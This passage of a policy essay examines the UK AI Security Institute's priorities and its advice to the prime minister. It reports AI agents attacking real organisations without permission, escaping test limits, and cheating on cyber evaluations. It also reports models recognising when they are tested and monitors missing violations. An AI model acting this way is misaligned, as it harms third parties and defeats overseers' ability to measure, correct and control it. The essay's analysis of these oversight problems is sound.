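Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and telling it how to argue raised it by as much as 27%. These are relative increases, so with a 51% gain, a model that had moved opinion by 10 points might move it by about 15. Tailoring the argument to the individual and using a larger model mattered less. The models persuaded people mainly by packing the conversation with information. The researchers then checked 466,769 factual claims the models had made and found that the methods that made models more persuasive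 also made them less accurate.

Only part of this study counts as work on present-day harms. People already ask chatbots about politics, and false claims in the answers are a form of misinformation, which most critics list among existing harms. The results would be useful to anyone worried about the next election.

The researchers mainly measured what models could be made to do. They trained some models to persuade, which ordinary users don't do, and looked for methods that a campaign or a hostile state might use. They did not measure how far chatbots had already changed anyone's vote. Institute staff study cyberattacks in a similar way, by drawing out a model's full ability and asking what someone could do with it. The Star listed the manipulation of human behaviour, along with cyberthreats and biological weapons, among the most serious potential risks the institute works on.

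Some smaller projects are more clearly about present-day harms. In April 2026 staff published a paper on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. They reported that the way a user phrases a message affects how sycophantic a model is. This can occur without anyone misusing the model or losing control of it. Staff also analysed 177,000 tools that AI agents use, to find out which tasks people give the agents. With the government's Future of Work Unit, they ran a pilot study of how much AI speeds up common office tasks.

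The subjects that remain match the skills of Summerfield, who is in charge, fairly well. He studies how people think and decide, and most of this research consists of experiments on users or measurements of how they behave with a model. The same methods would have suited research on fairness between groups. A team that can recruit 77,000 people to discuss politics with a chatbot could have tested whether teenagers from poorer families get worse career advice and act on it. Lack of skill therefore explains the neglect of bias even less well than it did in 2024. Peter Kyle's instruction in 2025 better explains why nobody has returned to the subject.

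### Evidence from the models

The institute also gained more evidence for its priorities. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of test results. It reports that models could complete about half of the cyber tasks suited to an apprentice, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself, success rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

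Progress on cyber tasks then got faster. By spring 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. The AI Security Institute also found that openly downloadable models trailed the best closed ones on cyber skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The gap matters for policy because a government can ask a company to withdraw a closed model but cannot recall one that people have already downloaded.

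Measurements like these depend on the test setup. Staff found in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of the institute's cyber evaluations, which could make them look more capable than they were. Standard tests may also understate ability, because they limit how much computing an agent can use. When staff raised the limit in an experiment, both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress changed. Neither problem casts doubt on the overall rise, but the exact rate of progress is less certain than a single doubling time suggests.

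The most striking evidence on loss of control came by accident, when AI agents in a routine cyber test that summer took sustained action against real people and organisations without the institute's permission. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. Staff disclosed the incident and investigated why the model had done it. They then built a new evaluation and reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did.

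Staff set out to measure how well a model could hack and ended up investigating why it had hacked someone they never asked it to. This is as clear a case as any at the institute of evidence changing what staff studied. It also weakens the distinction between security and loss of control, which seemed important when Kyle renamed the institute. Even an institute founded entirely by cybersecurity specialists would probably have been studying disobedient agents by the autumn of 2026.

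Some of the evidence now came from outside the institute's own tests. In a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the Labour MP Chi Onwurah described how OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Andy Burnham told MPs in November that an AI-enabled attack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. He said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined.

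That makes the evidence explanation much stronger for 2026 than for the institute's first years. The staff who began testing for self-replication in 2023 had no such incidents to cite and acted on a prediction that most governments did not share. Later events support their judgement about that risk, but they don't show whether discrimination deserved less attention, because the institute had stopped measuring it.

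### From the institute to Downing Street

Several of the institute's early leaders now advise the prime minister or run his AI policy. Leung had the most direct access because she was both the prime minister's AI adviser and the institute's chief technology officer, so she could report a finding and advise on the response. She left both full-time roles at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office announced that she would become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which Burnham's government had set up under Lord Vallance in July. She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

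Her work for the prime minister went well beyond catastrophic risk. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, credited her with securing an AI agreement with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones around the country. Those are priorities of a government that wants to speed up the growth of AI. She also seems to have given the institute's worries a hearing in Downing Street that no specialist in discrimination had. That is open to criticism, but it doesn't show that any particular decision was hers.

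Ollie Ilott, who ran the 2023 taskforce day to day, has moved in the same direction. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (August 2026) reported that he would lead the new taskforce, within the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet. He knows the institute's research and staff well, but he is a civil servant who first came from Downing Street, so his appointment is poor evidence for the theory that outsiders from the AI safety community captured the government.

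The institute also has influence abroad. Leung travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own institute in 2026. An Australian researcher who helped organise the visit told the New York Times that the British institute had become a template for others.

### The letter of 29 November

The best-documented case of staff advising a prime minister is a four-page letter that de Zoete and Burnikell sent to Burnham on Sunday 29 November 2026. The letter was about AI companies using AI to develop their next models. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement.

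Their main conclusion, though they remained "highly uncertain", was that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reported that they also told Burnham there were "no known methods" for making a model consistently do what its developers intend. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, reported their warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might arrive only "once it is already under way". If that is right, a government that waits for such evidence will act too late.

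ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the letter, sets out much of the evidence behind this:

- **Research by AI.** OpenAI said that each of its researchers directed, on average, almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of their own. At the start of the year it had been half a day. Anthropic said AI now led 26% of its research and development, up from less than 1% in February.
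- **Human checking.** About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. Its automated monitor had flagged about 100,000 records of their activity, and people had looked at about 50 of them.
- **Awareness of tests.** GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85% of the institute's trials, although the testers had tried to disguise them.
- **AI checking AI.** When GPT-6.2 Astra monitored another model, it missed 19% of known violations. It missed 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning.

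The last result is the least intuitive, because one might expect a monitor to do better with more information about what the other model was thinking. One possible explanation is that written reasoning that makes bad behaviour sound acceptable makes a monitor easier to persuade.

Much of this evidence came from the companies, and the letter also drew on METR, a group from the AI safety community that was one of the taskforce's first partners in 2023. METR had estimated from internal data that models were improving about twice as fast as before. Three years later, it was still supplying evidence to the government. It had become a source because companies gave it access to data that few others could see, which is a different kind of influence from personal connections.

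Burnham quoted two passages of the letter the next day to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other Commons committees. In the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he said that humans had to remain in control of AI and began to set out four principles. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks, possibly from inside the companies. Finally, AI should be a force for good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

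He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he wanted the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. The institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The recent Budget had put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

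Asked about his talks with AI companies, Burnham said of his warning, "It has come from the AI Security Institute", according to the transcript published by Byrne (2026) in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Ministers rarely speak so directly about their advisers, and the remark is the best single piece of evidence that the institute's staff can shape what a prime minister says.

Even so, he gave the institute only part of the credit, saying in the same answer that the warning had also come from talks with other leaders and with the AI companies, some of which thought intervention was needed. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before the letter's date. In September he had promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. Liam Byrne, the MP who asked the question, pointed out that his own committee had recommended similar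 principles two weeks earlier.

The letter alone is also unlikely to have changed Burnham's mind. He received it on a Sunday and announced a cabinet committee and four principles the next day, after taking what he called "considerable advice". Officials had probably prepared the announcement already, and the letter gave him a public statement of the evidence for it. The most important advice may have come in earlier, unpublished conversations.

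Neither of the two people who signed the letter came to government from an alignment laboratory or an effective altruist charity, which complicates the usual story about staff backgrounds. De Zoete, who was now warning a Labour prime minister about recursive self-improvement, is a former Conservative adviser. Burnikell was a career civil servant. They may have learned to worry about loss of control from the researchers around them, from the test results, or from both. Their views on AI risk seem to owe more to their work in government than to their careers before it.

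The institute also had an interest in the outcome. Burnham's third principle would create more demand for independent testing, and he offered the institute's expertise to companies and other countries. An organisation that studies a danger will rarely advise a minister to pay less attention to it, so it helps to have other sources for the same claims. On the acceleration of AI research, these included the companies' own figures and METR's estimate.

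### Criticism in autumn 2026

In 2023 and again in 2025, the institute's critics mostly said it was studying the wrong risks. By autumn 2026, the more prominent complaint was that it had too little power to deal with the risks it had chosen. In September, Onwurah asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments from companies were still enough after the Hugging Face attack. In October, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

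The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a similar case in its November report. The gaps it listed included the lack of a legal right to test models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, controls on how companies use models internally, and a power to stop dangerous activity. The concern about internal use follows directly from the evidence in the letter. As ai-monitor pointed out, companies can use their most capable models for months to develop the next generation before any outside body sees them, so a rule that applies only at release comes too late.

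Cavanaugh and Camilleri focused more on what the institute should do if companies stopped cooperating. They wanted it to help British testing firms become trusted providers, and to work on verifying AI development, identifying AI agents and tracing what those agents do. They also warned against stretching the technical staff too thinly, for example by turning the institute into a research funder, which it had already become through the Alignment Project. Ministers would need to widen the institute's remit before it could support ordinary testing firms as they proposed, and that work could bring staff closer to the systems that employers and public bodies use.

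Onwurah also objected to Matt Clifford, Sunak's former adviser, taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, much of whose publicly funded research relates to AI. She called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment the government had made before allowing it. Clifford did not work for the institute, and his new job is not evidence about the advice he gave in 2023, but it does make the critics' old worry about closeness to the companies harder to dismiss.

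It has become harder to say who should study bias. Kyle had left it to other programmes in the institute's old department, which has since been broken up. The institute is now in the Cabinet Office, and Narayan's post as AI minister spans the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Any official who still works on biased algorithms may now be in a different department from the people who can test the newest models before release.
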